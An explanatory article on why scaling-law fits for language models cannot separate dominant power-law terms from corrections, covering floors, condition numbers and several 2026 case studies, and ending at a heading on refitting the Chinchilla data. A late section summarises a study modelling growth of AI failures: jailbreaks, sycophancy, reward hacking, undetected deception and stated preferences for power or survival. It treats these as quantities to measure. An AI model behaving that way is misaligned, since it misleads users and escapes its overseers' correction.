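# When AI scaling-law fits cannot separate a dominant term from its corrections

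## Why several terms can fit the same data

A scaling law is a formula that gives a model's loss or performance as a function of its size, data or training compute. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Large models are expensive to train, so developers train a family of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a larger model before training it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) defines the exercise similarly, as estimating the loss of a costly model by training cheaper ones.

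Most of these curves are sums of several terms, but a training run gives only the total loss, not how much each term contributes. If two terms change almost together over the range of the small models, the data determine their sum but not the split between them. The split hardly matters within that range. Far outside it, the terms change differently, and the forecast depends on the split.

### The additive law and least squares

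The most widely used sum, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed for language models in 2022, is

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, or floor, the constant that the fitted loss approaches as N and D grow without limit. The other two terms shrink with scale. A and B are their coefficients, and α and β are their exponents. If α is 0.3, a tenfold increase in N multiplies its term by 10^(−0.3), which roughly halves it. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) writes the general case as a floor plus any number of such terms, one for each input.

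Fitting the law means choosing the five numbers E, A, α, B and β. Least squares takes, for each run i, the gap between the measured loss L_i and the loss that the formula gives, squares it, and adds up the squares:

S = Σ_i [L_i − L(N_i, D_i)]²

The best fit is the set of five numbers with the smallest S, the criterion Choshen and colleagues use. Much of the literature uses a similar one, which Mlodozeniec and Frei describe in detail. It compares the logarithms of the losses, so that errors count in percentage terms. It also squares only the discrepancies below 0.001 and counts larger ones roughly in proportion to their size, so that one stray run cannot distort the whole curve. Because the exponents enter nonlinearly, there is no closed formula for the best fit. Instead, a program starts from many points (4,500 in the original recipe), reduces the error step by step from each, and keeps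 the result with the lowest error. It returns one set of five numbers even if a quite different set would fit nearly as well.

### A sum of two power laws, worked through

A term is dominant if it accounts for most of the change over the range considered, and subleading (a correction) if it contributes less than the dominant one. Both labels depend on the range. Take

f(x) = x^(−0.3) + x^(−0.4)

with x standing for any measure of scale. Between x = 1 and x = 100 the faster term, x^(−0.4), accounts for 53% of the fall in f, so it is the dominant one there, narrowly. Between x = 100 and x = 1,000,000 the slower term accounts for 60% of the fall. The changeover comes at about x = 18, where the two terms are shrinking at the same rate. Whatever the coefficients, as long as they are positive, the smallest exponent wins in the end; the coefficients only determine how far away the end is.

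On log-log axes a pure power law is a straight line, and its slope is (minus) the exponent. A sum of power laws bends. Its local slope is the effective exponent, which Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, define for the loss above the floor as the rate at which the logarithm of the loss falls per unit of ln N. For a sum of terms A_i·x^(−α_i) the derivation takes two steps. The derivative of x^(−α) with respect to ln x is −α·x^(−α), and the derivative of ln f is the derivative of f divided by f. Hence

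α_eff(x) = −d ln f / d ln x = Σ α_i·A_i·x^(−α_i) / Σ A_i·x^(−α_i) = Σ w_i(x)·α_i

where w_i(x) is the share of f that term i supplies at x. The effective exponent is a weighted average of the true exponents, with the terms' current shares as weights. At x = 1 the two terms of the example are equal and the average is 0.350. At x = 100 the slower term supplies 61% of the total and the average is 0.339. A hundredfold increase in scale has moved the slope by about 0.011.

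The reason for so small a drift comes from differentiating once more:

dα_eff / d ln x = −Σ w_i·(α_i − α_eff)²

The slope changes at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. With two exponents 0.1 apart that variance is at most 0.0025, and a hundredfold range covers only 4.6 units of ln x, so the total drift cannot exceed 0.0115. Terms with similar exponents therefore leave very little curvature for a fit to work with. (The averaging picture assumes positive coefficients. In the theoretical model that Zhao and Ren analyse, one correction is negative, and then the effective exponent can fall outside the range of the true ones.)

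Suppose we measure f from x = 1 to x = 100 and fit a single power law through the two endpoints, which gives 2·x^(−0.344). Within that range, the fit's error is largest near x = 10, where it is about 0.7% too high. At x = 1,000,000 it is about 13% too low, because its slope stays at 0.344 while the true slope falls towards 0.3.

Allowing two terms does not cure this. Consider

h(x) = 0.151·x^(−0.2) + 1.848·x^(−0.3614)

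This second sum has the wrong exponents and very wrong coefficients, yet it stays within 0.1% of f over the range from 1 to 100.

| x | f(x) | Effective exponent of f | Error of the single power law | Error of the second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.350 | 0 | −0.05% |
| 10 | 0.899 | 0.344 | +0.7% | +0.01% |
| 100 | 0.410 | 0.339 | 0 | +0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0198 | 0.320 | −13% | +11% |

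The two wrong curves miss in opposite directions. The curves also differ in which term dominates. The faster term accounts for 87% of the fall in h between 100 and a million, whereas the slower term dominates in f. Real data would not easily rule out either of the two wrong curves. Choshen and colleagues find that retraining the same architecture with a different random seed can shift the loss by up to 3.5%, several times the largest error either makes within the range.

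The floor causes a similar problem, since a constant is a power law with exponent zero. Finding the slope of the remaining loss requires subtracting the floor first, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponents. The fits in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) show this effect on training data, where the exponent of a single power law changes with the assumed floor.

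### The Jacobian and the condition number

Degeneracy is a situation in which different parameter values fit the data almost equally well because changes in one offset changes in others. The usual way to look for it is through the Jacobian, a table with one row for each training run and one column for each fitted parameter. Each entry is a derivative, the amount by which the prediction for that run moves when that parameter moves slightly. For the additive law the five columns are

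∂L/∂E = 1
∂L/∂A = N^(−α)
∂L/∂α = −A·N^(−α)·ln N
∂L/∂B = D^(−β)
∂L/∂β = −B·D^(−β)·ln D

If two columns are proportional, a change in one parameter can offset an increase in the other, leaving every prediction and S unchanged. Columns are rarely exactly proportional, but they are often nearly so. The columns for A and α differ only by the factor −A·ln N, and ln N ranges only from 18.4 to 23.0 for models with 100 million to 10 billion parameters. The two columns are therefore nearly proportional, and a larger exponent combined with a suitably larger coefficient gives almost the same S.

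Choshen and colleagues compared the five fitted numbers across many model families and found that three combinations of them explained 99.49% of the variance. ln A rose along a clear line with α, as did ln B with β. Choshen and colleagues suggest that scaling laws may have fewer degrees of freedom than the formula allows. However, a similar line would appear if the data mostly fix the size of the term A·N^(−α) at some typical N₀, because ln A must then equal a constant plus α·ln N₀, whatever the true exponent is. Both explanations may be partly right, since the comparison runs across families rather than across refits of one dataset and so mixes real differences with estimation error.

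In the example, we can fix the two exponents at their true values, 0.3 and 0.4, and estimate only the two coefficients from measurements at x = 1, 10 and 100. A 1% increase in the first coefficient raises the three predictions by 0.50%, 0.56% and 0.61%. A 1% increase in the second raises them by 0.50%, 0.44% and 0.39%. These two sets of percentages are the columns of the Jacobian J in percentage terms, and they point in nearly the same direction.

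The condition number expresses this as a single figure. It is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ divided by the smallest, where J is the Jacobian and Jᵀ is its transpose. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition; some others use the condition number of J itself, which is the square root. The eigenvalues measure how sharply the misfit rises along different directions in parameter space, so the ratio compares the best-determined direction with the worst. Here it is about 120, so the coefficients compatible with the data form an ellipse about 11 (√120) times as long as it is wide. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) reports ratios above a million for biochemical models, which correspond to ellipses over a thousand times as long as they are wide.

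Inverting JᵀJ gives the uncertainties. With independent errors of 1% on each measurement, the first coefficient is uncertain by 5.6% and the second by 7.0%. The two errors have a correlation of −0.98, so when one estimate is too high, the other is almost always too low. Their weighted sum at x = 10 is uncertain by only 0.6%. These uncertainties apply when the exponents are fixed at their correct values. If the exponents are fitted too, much larger changes in the parameters can offset one another, as in the second sum h.

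The same problem arises outside machine learning. Substituting u = ln x turns a power law x^(−α) into the exponential e^(−αu), so fitting a sum of power laws is the same task as fitting a sum of decaying exponentials. *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, a study of models with many loosely determined parameters, calls that task famously ill posed. The logarithm makes the fit harder in practice, because a hundredfold range of x spans fewer than five units of u.

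### What more data could and could not separate

More data would remove some degeneracies but not others. Systems biologists, who fit large sets of differential equations to a few noisy measurements, have terms for the two kinds. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, call a parameter structurally non-identifiable if changes in other parameters can fully compensate for a change in it, leaving the model's output unchanged. A parameter is practically non-identifiable if its confidence interval is infinite with the data at hand but becomes finite with enough additional measurements of the same kind.

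Both cases occur in sums of power laws. In A·x^(−0.3) + B·x^(−0.3), the predictions depend only on A + B, so no amount of noiseless data could separate A from B. Zhao and Ren work this out for a floor plus three power laws, a model with seven parameters. If the three exponents coincide, the Jacobian has at most three independent columns, so the data can determine at most three combinations of the seven parameters. If two of the coefficients are zero, at most five columns are independent, because the exponent of an absent term has no effect on the predictions.

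If the exponents differ even slightly, every parameter can be recovered in principle. How hard this is in practice depends on the exponent gap multiplied by the range in ln N. Zhao and Ren show that, even if an analyst knows the gaps between the three exponents and fits only five parameters, the condition number of J has a lower bound that grows as the inverse square of that product when the product is below one, so halving the logarithmic range raises the bound fourfold. In the two-coefficient example, taking the three measurements at 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 instead of 1, 10 and 100 reduces the condition number of JᵀJ from 120 to about 20, and the uncertainty on the first coefficient from 5.6% to 1.7%. Cutting the noise to a third over the original range would reduce that coefficient's uncertainty by about the same amount. However, the larger runs that would separate the terms are often the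 ones whose outcome the developer wanted to forecast.

### What each diagnostic reveals and misses

The condition number is the easiest check. It needs no refitting, and Kricheli and colleagues recommend computing it for a planned set of runs before training any of them, using exponents from earlier work. But because it is a ratio, it stays at 120 in the example whether the noise is 1% or 0.01%, although at 0.01% both coefficients would be known to better than a tenth of a percent. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) defines sloppy models as those with eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, whatever their absolute level, and unidentifiable models as those with small eigenvalues. A model can therefore be sloppy but still identifiable. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) makes the same claim in its title and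 puts the start of sloppiness at a ratio of roughly a thousand. The condition number also changes with the units of the parameters, which is a reason to work with their logarithms.

A second weakness is that the Jacobian describes only one point in parameter space. Wieland and colleagues compare confidence intervals from the Fisher information matrix (in the simplest case, JᵀJ divided by the noise variance) with intervals from a fuller method. For nonlinear models, some of the matrix's intervals were too wide and others too narrow, and one was finite even though the data did not bound the parameter at all.

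Bootstrap scatter plots show more than a single best-fit estimate. The analyst refits the law to many resampled copies of the data and plots, for example, each estimate of ln A against the matching estimate of α. A long thin streak reveals a degeneracy, and its direction identifies the combination of the two that the data do fix. A round cloud is reassuring because it shows no such degeneracy. However, all the copies come from the same runs over the same range, so the scatter cannot reveal a term that matters only at larger scale. The spread also depends on the behavior of the search program as well as the noise in the data. If the program starts every refit from the same place, it may stop early along a flat direction each time, which makes the streak look shorter than it is.

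An analyst can trace the flat direction deliberately by holding one parameter at a series of values and refitting the others. For example, the analyst fixes α at 0.20, optimises the other parameters, records the best misfit, and repeats at 0.21, 0.22 and so on. Statisticians call the resulting curve a profile likelihood. If it rises steeply on both sides, the data determine the parameter. A completely flat profile indicates structural non-identifiability, and one that levels off on one or both sides before reaching the confidence threshold indicates practical non-identifiability. *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) illustrates this classification. Wieland and colleagues favour the method, partly because it allows asymmetric intervals and does not depend on whether the analyst works with A or ln A. Plotting the other parameters along the profile also shows which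 ones compensate for changes in the fixed parameter. However, every step requires a new optimisation, which can get stuck in a local minimum. A profile of α also doesn't directly show how well the data determine the forecast; for that, the analyst has to hold the prediction itself at a series of values.

The near-optimal set drops the one-at-a-time restriction. It contains all parameter values whose fitting error is within a stated tolerance ε of the best attainable, or in the notation of Mlodozeniec and Frei

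S_ε = {θ in Θ : L_fit(θ) − min L_fit ≤ ε}

where θ stands for the whole list of fitted numbers, L_fit for the fitting error and Θ for the region the search covers. Evaluating the law at some larger scale for every member of the set gives a band of forecasts, the prediction envelope. This is the most direct picture of what the data leave open, and it catches separate valleys that a local method would never visit. Its width depends on two choices, ε and Θ. A tolerance of 1% of the best error is not a confidence level, and membership of the set does not make a curve probable. If the analyst looks for the extreme members by local search, the band can only come out too narrow.

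All four methods assume that the formula is correct. Testing the fit on larger held-out runs avoids that assumption. Choshen and colleagues leave out the largest models in each family, fit the law to the rest, and measure the percentage error on the ones they left out. The best error they typically get is about 4%. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends the same sort of test and also checking the residuals, because a pattern in them suggests that the formula is missing something. Held-out tests check the forecast, which can be accurate even when the parameter estimates are unreliable. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) explains that predictions hold up as long as they depend on the same well-determined combinations of parameters as the data.

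That protection weakens the further a forecast extends. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), a second paper by Zhao and Ren, uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast error in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the small runs. A held-out run one step up therefore tests very little of a forecast four steps up. In the worked example, a held-out measurement at x = 1,000 would show that the single power law is 1.9% too low and the second sum 0.6% too high. Both would pass by the field's standards, but at x = 1,000,000 they are off by 13% and 11%, in opposite directions.

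When analysts can't get data with more range or less noise, they have to use information from outside the data. A constraint, such as a fixed floor, equal exponents or bounds on a parameter, excludes some of the parameter values that fit nearly as well as the best ones. A prior, which is a probability distribution over parameter values chosen before the data are used, favours some of these values over others. It largely decides the estimate for combinations of parameters that the data determine poorly.

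## The loss floor and slower terms in single-variable fits

The simplest scaling law has one variable and three parameters:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α)

Even three parameters are hard to separate, because the loss floor acts as a second power law with an exponent of zero. Any error in estimating the floor causes an error in the fitted exponent α.

The size of the error in α follows from the weighted average in the previous section. Suppose the true floor is E but the analyst subtracts E − δ from the measured losses. What remains is R(N) + δ, where R(N) = A·N^(−α) is the part of the loss that still shrinks with size. The local slope of this remainder on log-log axes is

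α_apparent = α·R / (R + δ)

which is the average of α and zero, weighted by R and δ. If the assumed floor is too low (δ above zero), the exponent comes out too small, and the error gets worse as N grows because R shrinks and δ does not. If the assumed floor is too high, the exponent comes out too large.

### A forced floor, worked through

The formula L = 1.7 + 406·N^(−0.34) has a coefficient and exponent close to those that Hoffmann and colleagues published for the model-size term of their law. It gives losses of 2.474, 2.054 and 1.862 at N = 10^8, 10^9 and 10^10. If an analyst fixes the floor at 1.6, subtracts it from these noise-free losses and fits a straight line to the logarithms of what is left, the fitted exponent is 0.262 instead of 0.34. The resulting curve misses the three losses by 0.015, 0.016 and 0.005.

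At N = 10^12 the two laws give losses of 1.68 and 1.73. The first is below the true floor, so under the true law no model of any size would reach it. (Least squares on the losses instead of their logarithms gives an exponent of 0.271 and a forecast of 1.67.) The table shows the same calculation for other assumed floors.

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest miss on the three runs | Forecast at N = 10^12 |
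|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.06 | 0.061 | 1.38 |
| 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.026 | 1.63 |
| 1.60 | 0.26 | 0.016 | 1.68 |
| 1.65 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 1.70 |
| 1.70 (true) | 0.34 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1.75 | 0.41 | 0.016 | 1.77 |

A floor of 1.75 fits about as badly as one of 1.60, although it is only half as far from the true value. This is because the floor has to stay below the lowest measured loss, and as it approaches that loss, the remainder (loss minus floor) at the right-hand end of the data shrinks towards zero. The floor has no similar lower limit. The uncertainty about a floor therefore usually extends further down than up, and the uncertainty about the exponent is skewed towards small values.

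Even the fit without a floor is off by at most 3% of the loss, and Choshen and colleagues found that a new random seed can change a result by 3.5%. However, the fitted line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, a pattern that would be clear with a dozen runs but could be mistaken for noise with three.

Three runs spaced tenfold apart also allow an exact solution, which makes the sensitivity easy to see. Call the losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ in order of size, and let r = (L₂ − L₃) / (L₁ − L₂). Then

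α = −log₁₀ r
E = L₃ − (L₂ − L₃)·r / (1 − r)

The estimates of the floor and the exponent both depend on the ratio of two differences in loss, 0.420 and 0.192. The losses are close together, so a small relative error in one of them becomes a much larger relative error in a difference. An error of 0.01 in the middle loss, about half a percent, moves the floor by 0.03 and the exponent by 0.03. The same error in the smallest model's loss moves the floor by only 0.007. With independent errors of 0.01 on all three runs, the floor is uncertain by about 0.05, the exponent by 0.04 and the forecast at 10^12 by 0.03. The forecast is less uncertain than the floor because a floor that is too low comes with an exponent that is too small, and the two errors partly cancel at 10^12, though less and less beyond it.

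### Leaving the floor out

Some published fits have no floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that omitting the floor can reduce the fitted exponent to less than half its proper value. By the formula above, the exponent halves when the omitted floor equals the shrinking part of the loss near the middle of the data. In the worked example, the floor is almost five times as large as the shrinking part at 10^9, and the exponent falls to less than a fifth of its proper value.

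Their study trains small transformers (the standard neural network design for language) on sequences much simpler than text. In one experiment, each sequence is a random walk on a random graph of about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, and the model has to predict the next node. The losses follow power laws even though neither the graph nor the walk contains one. The average exponent is 1.03 in model size with the amount of data fixed, and 0.75 in data with model size fixed.

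A smooth curve with a free floor can look like a power law without being one, so Barkeshli and colleagues compare each power-law fit with an exponential decay that also has a free floor. On the random graph, the power law's mean squared error is about 1/7 of the exponential's for model size and about 1/24 for data. This comparison is a useful check on the shape of the curve but a weaker check on the exponent, since the table above contains several power laws of the right shape with quite different exponents.

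Another advantage of the random walk is that its loss floor can be calculated. With unlimited data and a large enough model, the remaining loss is the entropy of the next step. Each node in this graph has about 13 neighbours on average, and the walk is equally likely to move to any of them, so the entropy is roughly the natural logarithm of 13, or 2.6. No comparable calculation exists for natural text, so the floor has to be estimated from the fit.

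The floor in a single-variable fit is not quite the irreducible loss, however. If D stays fixed while N grows, the additive law becomes

L(N) = (E + B·D^(−β)) + A·N^(−α)

and the constant in brackets includes the loss due to limited data. An analyst who carries a floor from one data budget to another will therefore get the exponent wrong even if the first fit was perfect. Under the additive law only this constant should change with D, while A and α stay the same. Barkeshli and colleagues let all three change, and on the random graph the size exponent has a standard deviation of 0.13 across data budgets. Some of that spread may be the floor-exponent trade, because each budget has its own floor to estimate, and some may be a real failure of the additive law, which in their view often fits significantly worse than the alternatives.

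They instead train a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D, then use its predictions to find the best loss for each compute budget. This avoids assuming a formula within the range of the runs. To extrapolate beyond that range, they fit these best losses with a constant plus a power law in compute, and the constant is again a loss floor.

### Floors estimated from very small models

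The smallest runs are the least useful for estimating a loss floor. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how small a model can be and still follow a scaling law. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters on educational web text, fitted the four sizes from 4 million to 34 million, and checked the forecasts against the larger ones. At each size they trained models with randomly drawn settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best result.

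That search mattered more than anything else in the recipe. With 4 draws per size no scaling law was visible, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Good draws were rarer for small models than for large ones. Only 7.9% of the draws at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A short search therefore leaves the smallest models with losses that are too high, which makes the curve look steeper than it is and raises both the fitted exponent and the fitted floor.

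With enough tuning, the small models' losses predicted those of models several times larger quite well. Lourie and colleagues then repeated the fit on independent samples, each with 128 runs at the four fitting sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but spread apart beyond it, and the estimates of the floor varied greatly between samples. The problem is the same as in the three-run example, but the range of sizes is much narrower, only about ninefold in N. Their fitting program restricted the floor to between 0 and 1 bit per character, which limited how far apart the estimates could get.

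Extrapolated far enough, every fitted loss curve approaches its floor. As Lourie and colleagues point out, comparing two model designs by extrapolating their scaling laws therefore becomes a comparison of two estimated floors, and neither estimate is reliable before the losses begin to level off.

Lourie and colleagues give an example in which the treatment of the loss floor changes which design comes out ahead. They compared two transformer designs that differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network at a steady scale. The original design puts these layers after each block's main computation (post-norm), and most current models put them before it (pre-norm). They trained both designs at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters and fitted scaling laws to the results. When each design has its own floor in the fits, post-norm overtakes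 pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested, but when the two share one floor, pre-norm stays ahead.

The held-out runs could not distinguish between the free and shared floors. Lourie and colleagues fitted the laws to the two smaller sizes and predicted the third, and both versions did comparably well. This is expected with only two sizes. Varying the amount of data at each size can determine B, β and the two sums E + A·N₁^(−α) and E + A·N₂^(−α), but two sums cannot determine the three numbers E, A and α. Any floor E below both sums can reproduce them exactly with a suitable A and α. The parameters are therefore structurally non-identifiable, as defined in the previous section, and only the search bounds constrain the floor within that range. A third size makes the system solvable, but the solution has the sensitivity to error worked out above.

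Lourie and colleagues conclude in favour of pre-norm, based on its advantage within the tested range, the difficulty of tuning post-norm at every size, and the shared-floor fit. A shared floor is a reasonable assumption for two designs trained on the same text, because the text's unpredictability does not depend on the network, but the fitted constant may include more than that unpredictability. Their conclusion is easier to trust than it would be for a new design, because the field had already settled on pre-norm by other means.

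They suggest choosing how many random draws each model size gets in order to make better use of a fixed budget. The calculation treats the fit as a straight line on log-log axes. If the floor is known, runs near the middle of the range have the least influence on the forecast and can be measured least carefully. If the floor is also estimated, the middle runs supply much of the information about curvature. In the three-run example, an error in the middle loss moves the forecast at 10^12 about five times as much as the same error in the smallest model's loss.

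### A gradual term in place of the floor

A power law with a very small exponent behaves almost like a constant over the range of most experiments. If the true loss contains such a term, a fit with one power law and a floor will count most of it as floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* allows for this. The study compares optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, and describes each one's loss as a function of training compute C by

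L(C) = a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f)

where a is the floor and all the optimizers share it. One of the two exponents is steep and the other gradual. As mentioned in the previous section, the exponent of a single power law fitted to these runs changes with the assumed floor, so the motive for a second term is clear. Whether the runs can determine it is a harder matter.

The models range from 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and the largest run uses about 19,000 times the compute of the smallest. That is a wide range by the standards of this literature. To see what it can resolve, let x be compute relative to the smallest run and consider two laws:

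L₁(x) = 1.0 + 2·x^(−0.10)
L₂(x) = 0.1 + 1.876·x^(−0.03) + 1.035·x^(−0.146)

These numbers are invented, not taken from the study's fits. Between x = 1 and x = 19,000 the two curves never differ by more than 0.4%, although one has ten times the floor of the other. The gradual term in L₂ starts at 1.876 and is still 1.40 at the end of the range, so it compensates for L₂'s lower floor. The steep exponent has to rise from 0.10 to 0.146 to make up for the part of the decline that the gradual term accounts for.

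The steep exponent is no better determined than the floor. If the gradual exponent were 0.02 instead of 0.03, a steep exponent of 0.123 would fit slightly better still. Each choice of gradual exponent has its own best steep exponent and pair of coefficients, and noise of half a percent would hide the differences between these fits. A curve of this form has five parameters, while the study has nine model sizes, all trained with a single random seed. Sharing the floor across optimizers removes some of this freedom but not most of it, because the shared floor can move down while each optimizer's gradual term compensates.

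Adding a second power law can improve a fit without making the fitted parameters individually meaningful. A very low fitted loss floor is not good evidence that language models could one day predict text almost perfectly, and a high one would not rule that out.

Forecasts differ less than the fitted parameters do, at least at moderate distances. After another thousandfold increase in compute beyond the fitted range, L₁ is 1.37 and L₂ is 1.32, a difference of 3.6%, even though their floors differ tenfold. A term with an exponent of 0.03 needs about ten billion times more compute to halve, so the low floor in L₂ has almost no bearing on any feasible run. The study's headline compute savings do not depend on the floor either, because the authors calculate them by interpolating linearly between measured losses to find how much compute the baseline optimizer would need to match each result.

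### A correction that only one parameter can produce

Some corrections are easy to identify, even in a law with an uncertain floor. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) found one in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, a study of language models on unreliable hardware. Chips that run at low voltage save energy but make arithmetic errors. McCourt and colleagues simulated a chip that detects its own errors and discards the affected results, so small blocks of the network's calculations drop out at random with probability p. They trained models with 8 million to 930 million parameters at seventeen values of p from 0 to 0.2.

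The standard additive law fitted the models trained without faults. For the others it left residuals with a clear bend in them when plotted against model size. McCourt and colleagues therefore changed the size term to

L_N = exp(α₀ − α₁·n − α₂·n²)

where n = ln(N/N₀) and N₀ is a reference size of 40 million parameters. With α₂ = 0 this is an ordinary power law with exponent α₁. With α₂ above zero the effective exponent is α₁ + 2·α₂·n, which rises as the model grows. The fitted α₂ increases with the fault rate and then levels off. The larger models thus make up some of the ground that the faults cost them.

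To check the estimates, McCourt and colleagues bootstrapped the fit 1,500 times at each fault rate and plotted pairs of parameters against each other. The ordinary coefficients were weakly correlated, and the curvature coefficient α₂ was essentially uncorrelated with every other plotted parameter. They argue that this is because nothing else in the formula can produce that curvature.

The direction of the bend supports this. As the previous section showed, the effective exponent of a sum of shrinking power laws with positive coefficients can only fall with scale. An extra gradual term or a floor set too low also makes the exponent fall. Neither can make it rise, so the fit has no easy substitute for α₂. In the optimizer study, by contrast, the floor and the gradual term both flatten the curve, so each can stand in for the other.

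However, a floor that is too high could imitate the bend, because it also makes the apparent exponent rise with scale. In the formula α·R / (R + δ), δ is then negative, so the apparent exponent grows as R shrinks. McCourt and colleagues could not determine the floor from their data, because even in the largest models the size term was still about half as large as the floor and the losses had not begun to level off. They fixed the floor at 1.55, the value that best fit the fault-free runs, for every fault rate and in all the refits. The plots therefore could not show whether the floor was correlated with any other parameter.

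There are other reasons to think the curvature is real. McCourt and colleagues report that a floor of 1.85 mainly changes α₁, which becomes about 0.3 for the fault-free models, and has little effect on the other coefficients. Subtracting the data term also makes the recovery at large sizes visible in the losses themselves. If faults affect the floor, they presumably raise it, so the assumed floor would be too low for the faulty models and would hide some of the curvature instead of creating it.

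The lack of correlation between α₁ and α₂ depends partly on the choice of N₀. Moving the reference size by a distance s in n changes α₁ by 2·α₂·s, so the two estimates would be correlated if the reference size were far from most of the runs. The forecasts would stay the same. Pairwise plots have this weakness in general, because they reflect how the analyst writes the formula as well as the information in the data.

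A well-determined correction does not guarantee a well-determined forecast. McCourt and colleagues measure the useful fraction of a faulty model's size, which is the size of the fault-free model that performs equally well divided by the size of the faulty one. This fraction first falls as models grow and then recovers. Whether the recovery lasts depends on how much the faults raise the loss floor. If the floors of the faulty and fault-free models differ by much more than the remaining size term, the useful fraction falls towards zero in very large models. If the difference stays small, the fraction can level off near one. The difference is indistinguishable from zero in the experiments because the size term is much larger at the sizes tested. McCourt and colleagues estimate that a reasonable extension of the experiment, towards 100 billion parameters, would take about 10^26 arithmetic operations.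 They suggest first testing simpler datasets, where small models already come close to the floor.

### Sums of growing power laws

The same mathematics applies to quantities that increase with scale. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) considers the effort needed to keep AI models safe as they get larger. For each type of risk, such as users talking a model out of its safety training, the effort needed to hold failures at a fixed level grows with scale N as a·N^α, where a and α depend on the risk. Canale compares this effort with a budget proportional to N. Scaling helps if α is below 1, because the effort takes a shrinking share of the budget, but that share grows without limit if α is above 1.

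The total over several risks is F(N) = Σ a_r·N^(α_r), with every a_r positive. Its effective exponent is again the weighted average of the individual exponents, but the rate of change has the opposite sign from before:

dα_eff / d ln N = +Σ w_r·(α_r − α_eff)²

The effective exponent rises with scale because the fastest-growing risks make up a growing share of the total. Canale proves that a straight line fitted on log-log axes has a slope between the effective exponents at the two ends of the fitted range. The slope is therefore lower than the effective exponent at every size above that range. The fitted law also underpredicts the total at those sizes, because the total is a convex curve on log-log axes, and a least-squares line through a stretch of a convex curve lies above the curve in the middle and below it past both ends.

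Sums of shrinking power laws are also convex on these axes, which is why the single power law in the previous section was 13% too low at a million times the starting scale. Both forecasts are too optimistic, one predicting too little loss and the other too few failures.

Canale illustrates the proposition with a toy model of four types of failure, using chosen rather than measured parameters. When the base exponent is 1, the failures grow with exponents of 0.60 (jailbreaks, or prompts that get around safety training), 1.00 (sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear), 1.15 (reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the training objective) and 1.30 (deception). At the starting size, they make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of failures, respectively. Developers detect and correct the first three types but never detect the fourth.

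A fit to the detected failures over a roughly eightfold range of sizes gives an exponent of 0.913, while the detected total eventually grows with an exponent of 1.15. Because the first exponent is below 1 and the second is above it, an observer of the small models would conclude that safety work was keeping up, although in the long run it would consume the whole budget. The fit underestimates the exponent of all failures, 1.30, by 0.39. Canale attributes 0.15 of this gap to the undetected category and 0.24 to curvature.

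In the toy model, a line fitted to the detected failures at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the starting size has a slope of 0.911. Extrapolated to 1,000 times the starting size, the line gives about 54% of the number of failures that developers would detect, and 28% of the total number.

The proposition requires positive coefficients and exponents that stay constant with scale, and the bias can reverse if these conditions fail. If some types of failure level off or disappear in larger models, the local slope can decline, and a small-scale fit will then overestimate growth. A measured failure rate must also level off eventually, since it cannot exceed 100%. The part of the shortfall that comes from undetected failures depends on the hardest failures to detect also growing fastest, and that part of the argument fails if they grow slowest. Canale recommends reporting the slope between each pair of neighbouring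 sizes next to the overall fit. Rising slopes make a finding that scaling helps provisional if the exponent is close to 1, while falling slopes mean that a finding of growing debt may not last.

Canale's measurements are separate from the toy model and much less striking. The first uses public data on spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models, in eight sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute needed to bring the success rate of one kind of attack below 10% grows as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. The local slopes increase with size, as they would in a mixture, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.06). A fit that leaves out the largest model still predicts the compute needed for that model to within the margin of error, so any underprediction one step ahead is too small to detect. The four smallest models alone give an exponent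 of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to constrain it much.

The number of training rounds also fell with model size, from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. Canale notes that this probably inflates the cost for small models and lowers the exponent, a bias unrelated to mixtures.

A second study avoids the problem by using the same recipe for every size of Qwen2.5, another open model family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changes with size (an exponent of −0.05), while the compute needed to correct stated preferences for things like power or survival grows with an exponent of 0.48. For both, the local slopes approach 1 at the largest sizes. The proposition predicts this pattern for a sum of growing terms, but a single process whose exponent rises with scale, like the one in the fault-trained models, would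 also produce it.

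## The Chinchilla data, fitted again

With two inputs instead of one, the additive law has five parameters to fit at once. The most closely studied runs are those of Hoffmann and colleagues, who proposed the law in 2022. They trained more than 400 transformers, with about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to find the best way to split a fixed amount of training compute between model size and data.

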